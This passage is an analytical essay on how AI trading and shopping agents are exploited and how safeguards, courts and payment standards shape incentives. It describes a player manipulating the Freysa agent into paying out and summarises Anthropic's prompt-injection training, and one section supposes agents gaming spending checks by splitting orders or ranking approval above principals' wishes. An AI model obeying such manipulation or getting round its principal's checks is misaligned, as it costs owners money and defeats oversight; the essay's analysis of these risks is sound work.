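On Solana, closing one leak seems to reduce attacks, but attackers then seem to look for others. Attacks peaked at 125,169 a day, just before the company Jito closed a temporary public queue, and averaged 20,663 a day after a last wave of validator delistings in October 2025. Changes in the amount of trading could explain part of this decline. Early on, a few validators handled a disproportionate share of the attacks. From 2025, the victims clustered around particular applications instead, which suggests that the applications had become the main leak.

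### Losses by autonomous agents

A sandwich attack takes a small part of one trade, but an autonomous agent with its own wallet can give away nearly everything in a single transaction. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, pashpashpash describes this from experience. He gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a Twitter account and a wallet with $50,000 in it, and told it to have fun. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online.

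Then the agent's software crashed because one of its tools had a name longer than 200 characters. The owner had to start a new session, which wiped the agent's working memory. The agent read its old messages and learned about its habit, but not about the tokens it already owned. When someone asked for about $320 for an uncle's medical treatment, the agent bought tokens worth roughly that much, checked its balance, saw 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them and sent them all. Chloe (2026), a writer for the crypto news site ChainCatcher, dates the transfer to 22 February 2026 and values it at about $440,000.

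The real loss was probably smaller, because the agent hadn't paid for most of the tokens and selling 5% of the supply at once would have pushed the price down. The publicity also increased trading in the token, which earned the agent fees. Its owner reports that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day. He had a reason to tell a good story, but his technical account is detailed and doesn't flatter him. He concludes that an agent should check its balance before and after a purchase.

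On the ledger, a theft can look like an agent's own bad decision. In March 2025 an agent called AiXBT sent 55.5 ETH, then worth about $106,000, to a stranger. Its maintainer said an intruder had got into the agent's control dashboard and queued instructions to pay. Better trading judgement would have done little to prevent this, because the intruder was using the owner's controls.

An attacker can also manipulate an agent without any special access. Freysa, an agent in a 2024 game, had instructions never to release its prize money, and players paid to send it messages. The winner convinced Freysa that its function for sending money was for receiving money, and it paid out about $47,000. None of the three agents lost money through circular preferences. Lobstar Wilde needed a better record of its holdings, AiXBT needed a more secure dashboard, and Freysa needed a payment control that messages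 could not override.

### Limits on an agent's wallet

Some wallets let the owner have ordinary software check each of the agent's payments before the private key signs it. The software can refuse payments above a set amount, cap daily spending, allow payments only to listed addresses, or require a second person's approval. Chloe argues that any agent with a wallet is a serious financial danger without such a check.

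A cap of $500 per transfer would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's gift if the software could value the token. A cap that counted only Solana's own currency would have let the transfer through. The $500 cap would have limited the theft from AiXBT only if the intruder couldn't raise the cap from the dashboard. It would not protect against a sandwich attack, which gives the agent fewer tokens for the same money.

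Wallet limits resemble card mandates, but a crypto owner has no card company to turn to if the check fails. No published study appears to have measured how many agents use wallet limits or how much money the limits save. The case for them rests on incidents like these, in which a simple limit would clearly have helped.

### A program that sold at 250 times the market price

Owners can ask a court to undo a trade. The best-known decision about trades between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

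Quoine ran a crypto exchange and also made most of the standing offers on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. The program stopped making offers, and within a week few were left. The exchange's software then flagged two customers' ether loans as at risk of default and bought ether for them at the best price available.

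That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its program normally based its prices on other traders' offers. In case there were none, its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, when ether was trading for about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

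Four of the five judges held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2, under which a filled order was irreversible. A risk statement on Quoine's website reserved the right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that the contract gave Quoine no such right.

Quoine also argued that the customers had bought by mistake. The majority replied that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. B2C2 would also have had to know about the mistake, but no person at either firm knew the trades were happening. The judges therefore asked whether, at any point from writing the program to the trades, Boonen had known that only a mistaken trader would accept such a price and had set out to profit from it. They accepted that he had mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect his firm if something unexpected happened.

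The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought any human trader would have recognised the mistake at once. B2C2 had emailed Quoine the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". No third party had relied on the trades, so he would have allowed Quoine to cancel them. The Singapore Law Review summarises his test as whether the mistake would be obvious to a reasonable person.

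His approach is closer to stock exchange rules, which apply regardless of what anyone was thinking. But Quoine could have avoided the lawsuit by writing a clear cancellation rule into its contracts, as exchanges do.

The Court of Appeal is Singapore's highest court, so the ruling is final there, although it left the amount of damages for later. The ruling may not fit AI agents well, because the majority relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, so that the same input always produced the same output. The developer of a language model can't foresee its offers in that way. The ruling does cover an operator who discovers that an agent is profiting from other people's errors and deliberately lets it continue, and that operator might have to give up the money.

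### Baiting the sandwich bots

Bots that exploit other traders can be naive too. In April 2023, two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, set a trap for several sandwich bots. BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* and UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026) explain how it worked:

1. The brothers put eight purchases in the public queue as bait. The bots prepared to buy the same tokens first and sell them afterwards.
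2. The brothers also ran a validator. When its turn came, a relay offered it a block that included the bots' trades. A relay is an intermediary that keeps a block's contents secret until the validator signs a commitment to publish it.
3. The validator signed with two fields set to zero, which made the block invalid. The relay didn't check those fields and revealed the contents.
4. The network rejected the invalid block. The brothers then published another, which kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the tokens the bots had just bought.

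The bots had paid high prices for tokens that were now almost worthless. They lost about $25 million in 12 seconds, and the validator paid a penalty of about 1 ether.

US prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud, among other crimes. The prosecutors called the scheme a "high-speed bait-and-switch", while the defence called it a legitimate strategy in a very competitive market, according to Raymond, in *Mistrial declared for MIT-educated brothers accused of $25 million cryptocurrency heist*. The jury couldn't agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025.

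On 16 November 2026, she acquitted both brothers. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the victim's decision, and she found none, as Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) explains. The brothers didn't promise the bots that the bait would appear in a particular block. According to BTC-ECHO, she also thought that people who place public orders aren't agreeing to be sandwiched. The zeros in the signature couldn't have influenced the relay's decision because it never checked those fields.

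That last point is a problem for owners of naive software, because the less a program checks, the harder it is to prove that a lie deceived it. An AI agent that reads a seller's claim and records that it relied on the claim could provide the evidence that was missing here.

Clarke described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use", according to Protos' *Code is Law*. She didn't decide whether the scheme was moral or whether it broke laws that prosecutors hadn't invoked. Since no jury had convicted the brothers, the constitutional ban on trying someone twice should rule out an appeal. The bots' owners could still try to sue.

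### Mango Markets

Clarke relied on an earlier decision about Avraham Eisenberg. In October 2022, Eisenberg drove up the price of MNGO, a token of the trading and lending platform Mango Markets. The platform's software valued his position at the inflated price and let him withdraw more than $100 million of other people's crypto. He later returned about $67 million under a deal that Mango's token holders approved.

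A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024, but Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict in 2025. According to the law firm WeirFoulds, the judge set aside two commodities convictions because Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico and prosecutors hadn't shown enough of a connection to New York. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the platform was automated, so Eisenberg couldn't have influenced it with false representations. Steptoe describes the wire fraud ruling more narrowly, as a failure to prove any material false statement. The difference could matter for AI agents because, on Steptoe's reading, someone who lies to an agent could still commit fraud.

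The judge didn't accept that anything the code allows is legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the rules of Mango's software didn't excuse the alleged manipulation of MNGO's price on other platforms. The judge assessed that conduct by its effect on the broader market.

Prosecutors appealed in 2026, arguing that the judge had "ignored critical evidence", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. The appeals court had apparently not ruled by late November 2026. Unlike the brothers, Eisenberg could still lose, because the court could restore the jury's wire fraud verdict.

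### Defences, exits and stronger exploiters

A market with so few refunds should be a good place to see whether losses make agents coherent. Mancino and Rezzoli followed 36,205 addresses after their first public sandwich attack. Within 60 days, 37.2% had used a private route for the first time. Among addresses attacked a seventh time, the figure was over 54%. Only about 6% to 7.5% made no further transactions in the 60 days after their first attack, depending on which of the study's figures one uses. Many of the others traded again the same day, perhaps because their owners hadn't noticed the loss.

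The attacks may not have caused all of the switching to private routing. Private routing was growing quickly anyway, and the study has no comparison group of similar traders who weren't attacked. Addresses attacked seven times also traded more, which gave them more chances to try a private route. Those that switched had lost about as much as those that didn't, so the size of the loss doesn't seem to have driven the decision.

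Even if the attacks caused the switching, a trader can change routes without changing their preferences. Lobstar Wilde's owner also drew a practical lesson, about checking balances.

The exploiters have adapted at least as much as their victims. Heimbach and colleagues conclude that the seven bots specialising in private Ethereum orders belong to one entity, which seems to have changed its methods as the auctions changed. In Mancino and Rezzoli's data, one bot carried out nearly two-thirds of the private attacks. Public records link it to the name JaredFromSubway.eth, and Protos reports that a bot of that name has lost $7.5 million to a trap. Its operator now has good reason to make it better at detecting traps, which would also make it a more capable exploiter.

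The evidence so far points to better defences and stronger exploiters, with few exits and no sign of more coherent preferences. But nobody seems to have tested for coherence directly. Because the ledger is public, researchers could measure thousands of addresses before and after an attack, using the money-pump index that Echenique and colleagues applied to grocery shoppers. They would need to separate people from programs and compare the victims with addresses that traded as often but weren't attacked. If losses make preferences more coherent, the index should fall further among the victims, even in trades unrelated to sandwich attacks.

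## What protection does to the pressure toward coherence

Crypto traders who lost money to sandwich attacks often changed how they sent their orders, but there is no evidence that their preferences changed. They bore almost the whole loss. Someone who can return a coffee machine their agent bought, or dispute the card charge, bears less of the loss and so has less reason to fix the agent. Whether anyone else has a reason to fix it depends on who pays for the remaining losses and whether anyone who can change the agent hears about them.

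| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Who bears the remaining loss | Whether someone who can fix the agent finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing traders, for the naive saver | Plans that change from day to day | The saver, through trading costs | Rarely, because each trade looks normal |
| Caps on card fees | Late payments | The card holder, who pays a smaller fee | Yes, the card holder sees the fee |
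| Research and prepayment rules in Anthropic's shop | Careless quotes and unpaid orders | Whoever funds the shop | Yes, the developer's own staff were the customers |
| The right to withdraw from an online purchase | Any bad purchase the buyer notices in time | The shop, apart from return postage | The developer does only if the buyer complains |
| Signed card mandates | Spending above a limit | The principal, for bad purchases within the limit | The provider can see refused payments, but not overpriced purchases |
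| A marketplace's refund guarantee | Goods that never arrive or differ from the listing | The seller or marketplace; the buyer if the price was merely high | The marketplace does, but an outside developer may not |
| Cancelled stock trades | Trades at extreme prices | The firm, for errors inside the threshold | Yes, the firm runs the program |
| Brokers' order limits | Runaway orders | The firm or its customer, up to the limit | Yes, the broker refuses the order |
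| Private crypto orders | Sandwich attacks | The trader, when an order leaks | Only if the trader studies the ledger |

A trading firm with a faulty program pays for the damage, usually learns of it the same day and employs people who can correct the code. With a shopping agent, these roles are often split among different companies. When a buyer sends back the $180 coffee machine, the shop records a return and the bank records a refund, but the developer may see only a completed order. If the developer trains its next model on completed orders, it could reward the mistake.

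### When a repair is worth its cost

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how protection affects the decision to repair an agent. The agent makes 1,000 trades a year, and in 1% of them an exploiter takes $200. A repair that prevents these losses for a year costs $500.

Without protection, the agent loses $200 ten times a year, or $2,000 in total, so the principal saves $1,500 by paying $500 for the repair. If a safeguard caps each loss at $50, the agent loses $500 a year and the principal only breaks even on the repair. If a safeguard instead refunds 80% of each loss, the yearly loss falls to $400, and the principal does better to leave the agent naive. The same is true of any refund above 75%.

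| Protection | Principal loses | Someone else loses | Exploiters gain | Who gains from a $500 repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 | The principal |
| $50 cap on each loss | $500 | $0 | $500 | Nobody; the principal breaks even |
| 80% refund from a card company | $400 | $1,600 | $2,000 | The card company, if it can get the agent repaired |
| 80% refund from the developer | $400 | $1,600 | $2,000 | The developer |
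| 80% refund recovered from exploiters | $400 | $0 | $400 | Nobody |

The cap and the card company's refund leave the principal with similar losses, but the cap takes $1,500 away from the exploiters and the refund takes nothing from them. The refund might therefore attract more exploiters. If their share of trades rose from 1% to 1.25%, the principal would lose $40 on each of 12.5 trades, or $500, and would be back at the break-even point.

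When the developer pays the refunds, it has a stronger reason to fix the agent than any single user had. With 1,000 users, it would pay $1.6 million a year, and one update could fix every copy. It could raise its prices to cover the refunds, but a rival with a better agent could then undercut it. If a card company pays the refunds, it has to put pressure on the developer because it can't rewrite the agent itself.

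Nothing in the model makes the agent coherent. Suppose the $500 repair is a rule to check prices before paying, and it prevents nine of the ten losses. Making the agent's preferences fully consistent would prevent the tenth but cost another $5,000 a year. Even a principal with no protection would buy only the price check, because spending another $5,000 would save just $200. In this case, a safeguard can remove the reason for the narrow repair, but the losses were too small to justify making the agent coherent even without the safeguard.

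### Defences that outlast the danger

Biologists speak of relaxed selection when a change in the environment weakens or removes something that had kept a trait in a population, such as a danger that had maintained an animal's defences. *Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti et al., 2009) reviews cases ranging from orchids to wallabies. Biologists can often predict how a species will evolve when a strong new danger appears, but they can't make a clear prediction about the loss of a danger without knowing what else affects the trait.

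A defence that uses a lot of energy or interferes with something else tends to disappear quickly once it is no longer needed, while one that does neither fades slowly through random mutation, if at all. California ground squirrels near Lake Tahoe have lived without rattlesnakes for an estimated 70,000 years. They have lost nearly all their resistance to the venom, but they still recognise a rattlesnake and throw sand at it. Arctic ground squirrels have lived without snakes for about three million years and have neither defence.

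Shopping agents' defences also differ in how much time and computation they take. The checking procedure that Li and colleagues gave their agent made it much slower, so a developer whose users can get refunds has a reason to remove it. Once a model has been trained to ignore fake countdowns, doing so takes almost no extra computation, and the behaviour might last through many versions.

A trait can also survive because it shares genes or nerve pathways with another trait that is still useful. Lahti and colleagues call this buttressing pleiotropy, though they note that nobody has shown it directly in a natural population. Consistency could persist in AI systems for a similar reason if it comes with general reasoning ability, which developers want anyway.

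Even a single predator can be enough to preserve defensive behaviour among tammar wallabies. If the same AI model serves both shoppers with refund rights and crypto traders without them, losses in the crypto market could likewise give its developer a reason to keep defences that shoppers hardly need.

Defensive behaviour can also return faster than it evolved. Moose that grow up without predators are less vigilant, but mothers who lose calves to returning wolves quickly become more watchful. Animals that lose their defences in captive breeding programmes may not get the chance to relearn them, and can die at higher rates after release. An agent tested only in markets with refunds could do equally badly in a market without them.

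The analogy is weaker for coherence than for these practical defences. Relaxed selection concerns traits that a population already has, whereas the coherence argument predicts that agents will acquire a new one. If an agent was never coherent, protection can only remove a reason for it to become coherent. Software also doesn't mutate by itself. A model's parameters stay the same until someone retrains it, and its developer can choose to keep a defence that nobody currently needs.

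### Safer cars and riskier driving

Protection might also lead people to take more risks, which economists call offsetting behaviour. Suppose a seat belt halves a driver's chance of dying in a crash, but the driver feels safer and crashes twice as often. The driver's overall risk of death hasn't changed, but the risk to pedestrians has doubled.

The economist Sam Peltzman looked for this effect after the US introduced car safety rules in the 1960s. His *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) found evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking". According to Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman concluded that extra deaths among people outside the cars offset the lives the rules saved among occupants.

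Several later studies found a smaller effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the safety equipment's direct benefits appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

Seat belt laws also seem to have saved lives overall. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) found that belt use reduced traffic deaths, though by much less than the government had estimated. They found no significant support for the theory that drivers compensate by taking more risks. FORRT's entry of the same title, in a register of repeated studies, records a successful replication from 2023. The replication linked stricter belt laws, which let police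 stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, to 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles.

The evidence for complete offsetting is weaker than it first appears. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, during which 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the paper suggests that drivers used the extra safety to make faster trips.

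However, the sample contained only 16 accidents in which someone was clearly injured or worse. Engineers had estimated that early airbags would reduce the chance of injury by 20%. Even if every car in those accidents had lacked an airbag, fitting them would have prevented only about three injuries, too few for the study to detect reliably. The study also found no change in collisions, but we would expect that if drivers hadn't changed their behaviour, because airbags don't prevent collisions. The result for antilock brakes fits the theory better, but the researchers had no record of how fast anyone drove.

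*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers gain far more from speed than commuters do, so they probably respond more strongly to safer cars.

Peltzman calls his 1975 paper "a primitive piece of work" in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He says his critics accept the basic theory and the continuing debate is over the size of the effect in particular cases. He also denies that he opposes seat belts.

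A card company's refunds won't make an AI agent reckless unless someone trains or tells it to take them into account. But its principal might become reckless and, for example, raise a $100 spending limit to $500 or approve orders without reading them. This partly benefits the principal, who saves time, though honest sellers may have to handle more returns.

Winston and colleagues also found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy cars with airbags or antilock brakes. Careful people may likewise choose agents with stricter limits. Comparing protected agents with unprotected ones could then overstate how much the limits reduce losses, because careful users would have lost less anyway.

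### Insured banks

Banks provide clearer evidence of moral hazard. When a government insures deposits, customers have less reason to withdraw their money at the first rumour of trouble, but also less reason to avoid a risky bank. The bank's owners keep the profits if its loans do well, and the insurer covers much of the loss if they don't.

Some US states insured deposits at certain banks before the federal government began doing so nationally in the 1930s. Charles Calomiris and Matthew Jaremski compared insured and uninsured banks from that period in *Stealing Deposits* (2019). Customers limited risk-taking at uninsured banks. Insured banks took more risks and competed aggressively for their uninsured neighbours' deposits.

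*Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?* (Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache, 2002) studied 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where institutions were weak and coverage was generous. *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?* (Deniz Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Min Zhu, 2014) found that banks in countries with deposit insurance took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis but were safer during it. These results suggest that insurance can both weaken discipline and prevent panic, and that the balance depends on how well governments supervise banks.

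A bank takes extra risks deliberately because it hopes to profit from them. A naive shopping agent gains nothing from overpaying for a coffee machine, so even with refunds, its developer has less reason than a bank has to add risk on purpose. The developer may still skip expensive tests if someone else pays for the mistakes. US deposit insurance addresses this problem by charging riskier banks higher premiums. A company that insured purchases by AI agents could charge more for agents that often made mistakes, which would restore some of the incentive to prevent mistakes that refunds had removed.

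### Protection and practice

People who are shielded from the consequences of their mistakes may never learn to avoid them. Klick and Mitchell (2006), in *Government Regulation of Irrationality*, call this danger cognitive hazard. Unlike moral hazard, it doesn't require anyone to choose to be careless. A cardholder who stops checking due dates because the late fee is low is responding to an incentive, which is moral hazard, while one who has never had to check them may not know how to manage a bill.

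Klick and Mitchell argue that regulators should weigh the harm a bias does against the chance that protection will make the bias worse, and consider whether teaching people would work better. Klick returned to the argument in Cato Unbound (2010), writing that the more we protect people from making decisions, the less they will invest in learning to make them. His evidence there was mostly anecdotal, including an orientation session for new law students at which parents filled a third of the room.

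The legal scholar Jeremy Blumenthal replies in *Expert Paternalism* that people often fail to learn from their mistakes even when nobody protects them. He notes that a person may face a decision only once, or a mistake may be too dangerous to repeat, and that learning isn't automatic in ordinary situations either. The credit card studies partly support both sides, since people did learn from fees but soon relapsed. Protection can't reduce learning much where people learn little from their losses.

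The case for letting AI agents lose money is weaker than the case for letting people do so, because a developer can run an agent through thousands of simulated shops, let it lose imaginary money and train it on the results. People can practise too, as pilots do in flight simulators, but practice is much cheaper for software. Protection in the real market then prevents learning only if the developer relied on real losses to find out what to practise. A safeguard could supply that information without the loss by reporting each blocked purchase to the developer.

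### How losses reach an AI system

Losses could change AI agents in at least four ways. An agent could learn from its own experience, its developer could retrain it, users could switch to a better product, or the losses could bankrupt whoever runs it. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, instead groups the forces that make AI systems more capable into three: people's work on them, selection among systems, and AI's help in building AI. He thinks selection could come partly from developers choosing which systems to work on and partly from money flowing to the more capable ones.

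An agent's own learning has had little effect so far in well-documented cases. The models behind these agents generally don't change while they work, so the agents learn mainly by keeping notes or reading their past messages. Claudius kept notes and still went back to offering discounts, and Lobstar Wilde's old messages didn't stop it from giving away its tokens. A note such as "check the balance first" could prevent a particular mistake if the agent reads and follows it.

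Changes by developers seem to have helped Claudius far more than its own notes did. Retraining can affect more agents than a note can, because the developer can use the new model in every copy of the agent. But the developer has to know about the losses and care enough to fix them, and the retrained agent needn't be coherent, because the developer wants whatever change improves the test results.

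Users can put pressure on developers by leaving, but only if they can tell which agent serves them better. In Project Deal, people who had the weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair. Refunds could weaken this pressure further, because a user who gets the money back has less reason to change products. A company that buys thousands of items a month can compare agents more easily, and published tests could help ordinary users do the same.

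Bankruptcy happens to people and firms, not to the agents they use. Knight Capital lost its independence after its software failed, but a company that sells a shopping agent can prosper while its users lose money. A crypto agent with its own wallet comes closer to bankruptcy, since it can't trade once it runs out of money, but its owner can refill the wallet or start another copy with the same flaws. Bankruptcy would select among agents only if owners stopped copying the ones that failed.

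Losses therefore currently change AI agents mainly through developers' decisions, with some influence from users who can measure results. This affects which safeguards most weaken the pressure toward coherence. A refund can maintain that pressure if the developer pays for it or at least hears about it, but it removes much of the pressure if it compensates the user without the developer knowing.

### Developers who train against manipulation anyway

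Developers might make agents harder to exploit no matter how much protection the market offers, because a successful attack can embarrass a company or expose its customers' data even if every customer gets a refund. Anthropic's *Mitigating the Risk of Prompt Injections in Browser Use* (2025) describes training Claude on simulated web pages containing hidden instructions and rewarding it for recognising and refusing them. In Anthropic's tests, attacks still succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 about 1% of the time, which the company called a meaningful risk.

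This is a good reason to doubt that refunds would leave agents as naive as they are now. The same training also helps agents that read emails or write software, where consumer law offers little protection. Newer models resist manipulative shops, which could be due to this training or to general improvements in reasoning.

But developers won't train against every kind of exploitation equally. They have more reason to stop an agent from sending a customer's password to a thief, which makes the news, than from paying $99 for a $70 coffee machine, which may please the user. Market incentives still matter for less noticeable losses like the second.

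Training against manipulation also improves an agent's coherence less than its safety from fraud. It teaches the agent to distrust certain messages, but an agent that rejects every hidden instruction can still have circular preferences.

### Limits that seem to demand consistency

A safeguard might itself make an agent more consistent. A signed mandate requires the principal to state what the agent may buy and how much it may spend, and the agent must then keep every purchase within those limits. This resembles the contract that the naive saver needed, because a limit set on Monday still applies on Friday, even if the agent's preferences have changed.

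However, a limit rules out some purchases without ranking the rest. A limit of $1 per swap would allow every step of the $3 money pump. A total limit would stop the trades, but the agent's preferences would still be circular.

Ordinary software could do better by keeping a record of what the agent has owned. Before each swap, it could check whether the trade would leave the principal with goods it had held earlier and less money than it had then. In the $3 example, the software would allow the first two swaps and refuse the third, which returns the agent to A with $97. It could warn the principal after the first refusal. The agent would be left with B and $98, so the software would limit the loss but not recover the $2 already spent.

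An outside observer would see the agent and the software together behave more consistently than the agent alone. This matters for the coherence argument, because the pressure to avoid losses could make the whole system more consistent without changing the model itself. If someone later used the model without the software, the old behaviour would return. Stated requirements alone also seem to add little in shopping, where Li and colleagues' checking tool helped far more than their fixed list did.

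### Agents that learn to pass the checks

A safeguard can also pressure developers to train agents to get orders accepted, whether or not the orders are good choices. If a wallet refuses an agent's order, the user may get annoyed and the developer may lose a sale. An agent with a $100 limit per purchase could pass the check by splitting a $180 order into two payments of $90, or by choosing a bad machine for $99.

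Losses shifted similarly in Anthropic's shop, where discounts fell under Seymour Cash but refunds and store credits grew. Nobody had trained the agents to get around a check, and several things changed at once, so the example shows only that an agent can improve on the measure its owners are watching while losing money elsewhere. A company that registered only agents with few disputed purchases could have the same problem, because overpayments that nobody notices are not disputed.

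Better checks can reduce the problem. A total spending limit stops the split order, and random comparisons with other shops' prices could catch the $99 machine. Each new check blocks one more way to exploit the agent, and the developer may find it cheaper to improve the agent generally than to train it for every check separately. Selection for passing checks would then favour good purchases.

Protection could also increase the pressure toward goal-directed behaviour, with the agent putting the approval of its orders ahead of the principal's wishes. One trick may be enough to get around a single spending limit, but getting around many different checks takes planning, and a model that did so reliably would be pursuing a goal across many situations. None of the experiments on shopping agents has tested for this, and it would probably happen only if developers rewarded approved orders heavily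 and rarely checked whether the purchases were any good.

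## Who writes and enforces the rules for agent markets

A check on an agent's orders is useful only if someone can make shops, wallet providers and developers apply it. So far, private companies have written most of the detailed rules for agent payments, while public authorities mostly rely on existing laws. Private networks can act within days, but forcing an unwilling company to repay its customers may require a court.

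### Standards from the companies that will use them

In April 2026 Google transferred ownership of AP2, its standard for signed mandates, to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys (Google, *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). On 28 April the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop payment standards from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a framework Mastercard built with Google. According to Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 covers how users give an agent permission, and Verifiable Intent turns that permission into evidence others can check.

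Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on payments. A second group, on how agents prove whom they act for, has chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI and vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. These companies can put a standard into use quickly because they run many of the products that need it. But no consumer organisation chairs either group, and Nawrocki (2026) points out in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that donating the protocol helps keep Google deeply involved in the field.

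Six card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, own EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards. On 1 September, EMVCo (2026) published a draft framework for agents' card payments and asked for comments by the end of the month. The draft focuses on permissions that cover many purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent allowed to spend $300 a month on groceries.

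Suppose an agent with a $300 limit spends $70 through one wallet, $90 through a second, $80 through the first and $75 through the second. It has spent $315, but neither wallet has handled more than $165. EMVCo proposes "Intent Services", a shared record that companies involved in a payment could consult and update. The second wallet's provider could then see that only $60 was left and refuse the last order. This could close the gap in AP2 when an agent uses one mandate with two credential providers, though whoever kept the record might learn a lot about the household. Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) stresses that the framework is not a final set of rules.

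Neither body can fine a shop. Card networks can get companies to follow a standard by changing who pays for losses, as they did with chip cards in the US. Before October 2015, the customer's bank usually bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit card in a shop. After that, the loss generally fell on the shop's side if the card had a chip and the shop's terminal couldn't read it. No federal law required chip terminals, but shops now had a reason to buy them. The networks could similarly make a wallet provider pay if its wallet let through a $180 order without checking it against a $100 mandate.

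### What each rule-maker gains, sees and controls

| Rule-maker | What it gains | Whom it can sanction | What it can observe | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and Mastercard | Fees on card payments | Banks, and through them shops; registered agent providers | Payments, disputes and any mandates it receives | Mainly banks, under network rules |
| FIDO Alliance and EMVCo | A common standard for their members' products | Companies that want certification | Test results, but not normally purchases | Applicants, under the body's own procedures |
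| A marketplace | Commissions, advertising and customer data | Its sellers and account holders | Listings, orders and complaints on its own site | Sellers, usually to the marketplace first |
| FTC | No share of sales | Most businesses, but not banks | Complaints, and records it demands | Companies, in federal court |
| CMA | No share of sales | Businesses that break UK consumer law | Complaints, and records it demands | Companies, in court |
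| European Commission, under its proposals | No share of sales | Larger companies that harm consumers in most of the EU | Complaints, and records it demands | Companies, in the EU's courts |

Private rule-makers see more of what happens in these markets than public authorities do, but they also have more to gain from the sales. A card network wants customers to trust agents enough to use them, so it has good reason to stop fraud. It has less reason to stop overpriced purchases, because it earns a fee whether or not the price is fair. A public authority has no stake in the sale, but it may hear about a problem only after thousands of people have complained.

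No single company has all the records of a purchase. *Who Said 'Buy'?*, by the lawyers Wagner and Mushahwar, advises companies to check whether their contracts give them the agent logs and intent records they would need in a dispute. Shoppers can't negotiate such contracts, so they would benefit most from a legal right to these records.

### A fast expulsion and a slow refund

On 4 December 2020, a *New York Times* column accused Pornhub of hosting videos of rape and child abuse. Six days later, Mastercard and Visa blocked their cards on the site. They didn't need a court order, because their contracts with banks let them decide which merchants may take their cards. A card network could cut off a shopping agent in the same way by cancelling its payment tokens.

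This power is dangerous for anyone the network wrongly accuses. Mastercard keeps a list, called MATCH, of merchants that banks have dropped for reasons such as fraud or too many chargebacks. An entry lasts five years, and generally only the bank that made it can ask for its removal. Other banks check the list before they accept a merchant, so a mistaken entry can stop an honest shop from taking cards.

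Customers of an expelled shop can get some of their money back through chargebacks, but only if they notice the loss before the deadline. A court order can cover people who never complained. In June 2023 the FTC sued Amazon over its Prime subscription. According to a document published by the OECD, the FTC alleged that customers could join with one or two clicks but had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel. Amazon settled in September 2025, days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to a court order requiring it to pay a $1 billion penalty and refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million customers.

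That took 27 months from the start of the lawsuit, and some of the customers had signed up in 2019. A small shop set up to exploit agents could close and hide its money long before a court ruled. A network that suspends the shop early may protect more money than a later judgment could recover.

### American regulators and existing law

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson wants to apply existing law to AI agents. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports that he thinks businesses using agents remain responsible when something goes wrong. On 25 September he also suggested that developers who instruct agents should be liable for the resulting harm, according to CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*. He said he would resist describing agents as having their own wills and desires, and compared them to tools that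 do what someone tells them.

The comparison fits a shop that tells its agent to invent a countdown, but it fits the coffee-machine purchase badly because nobody told the agent to exceed its limit. In the US, the law on defective products generally doesn't compensate people who have only lost money. The EU's new product liability directive, which national laws must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't cover the $80 either.

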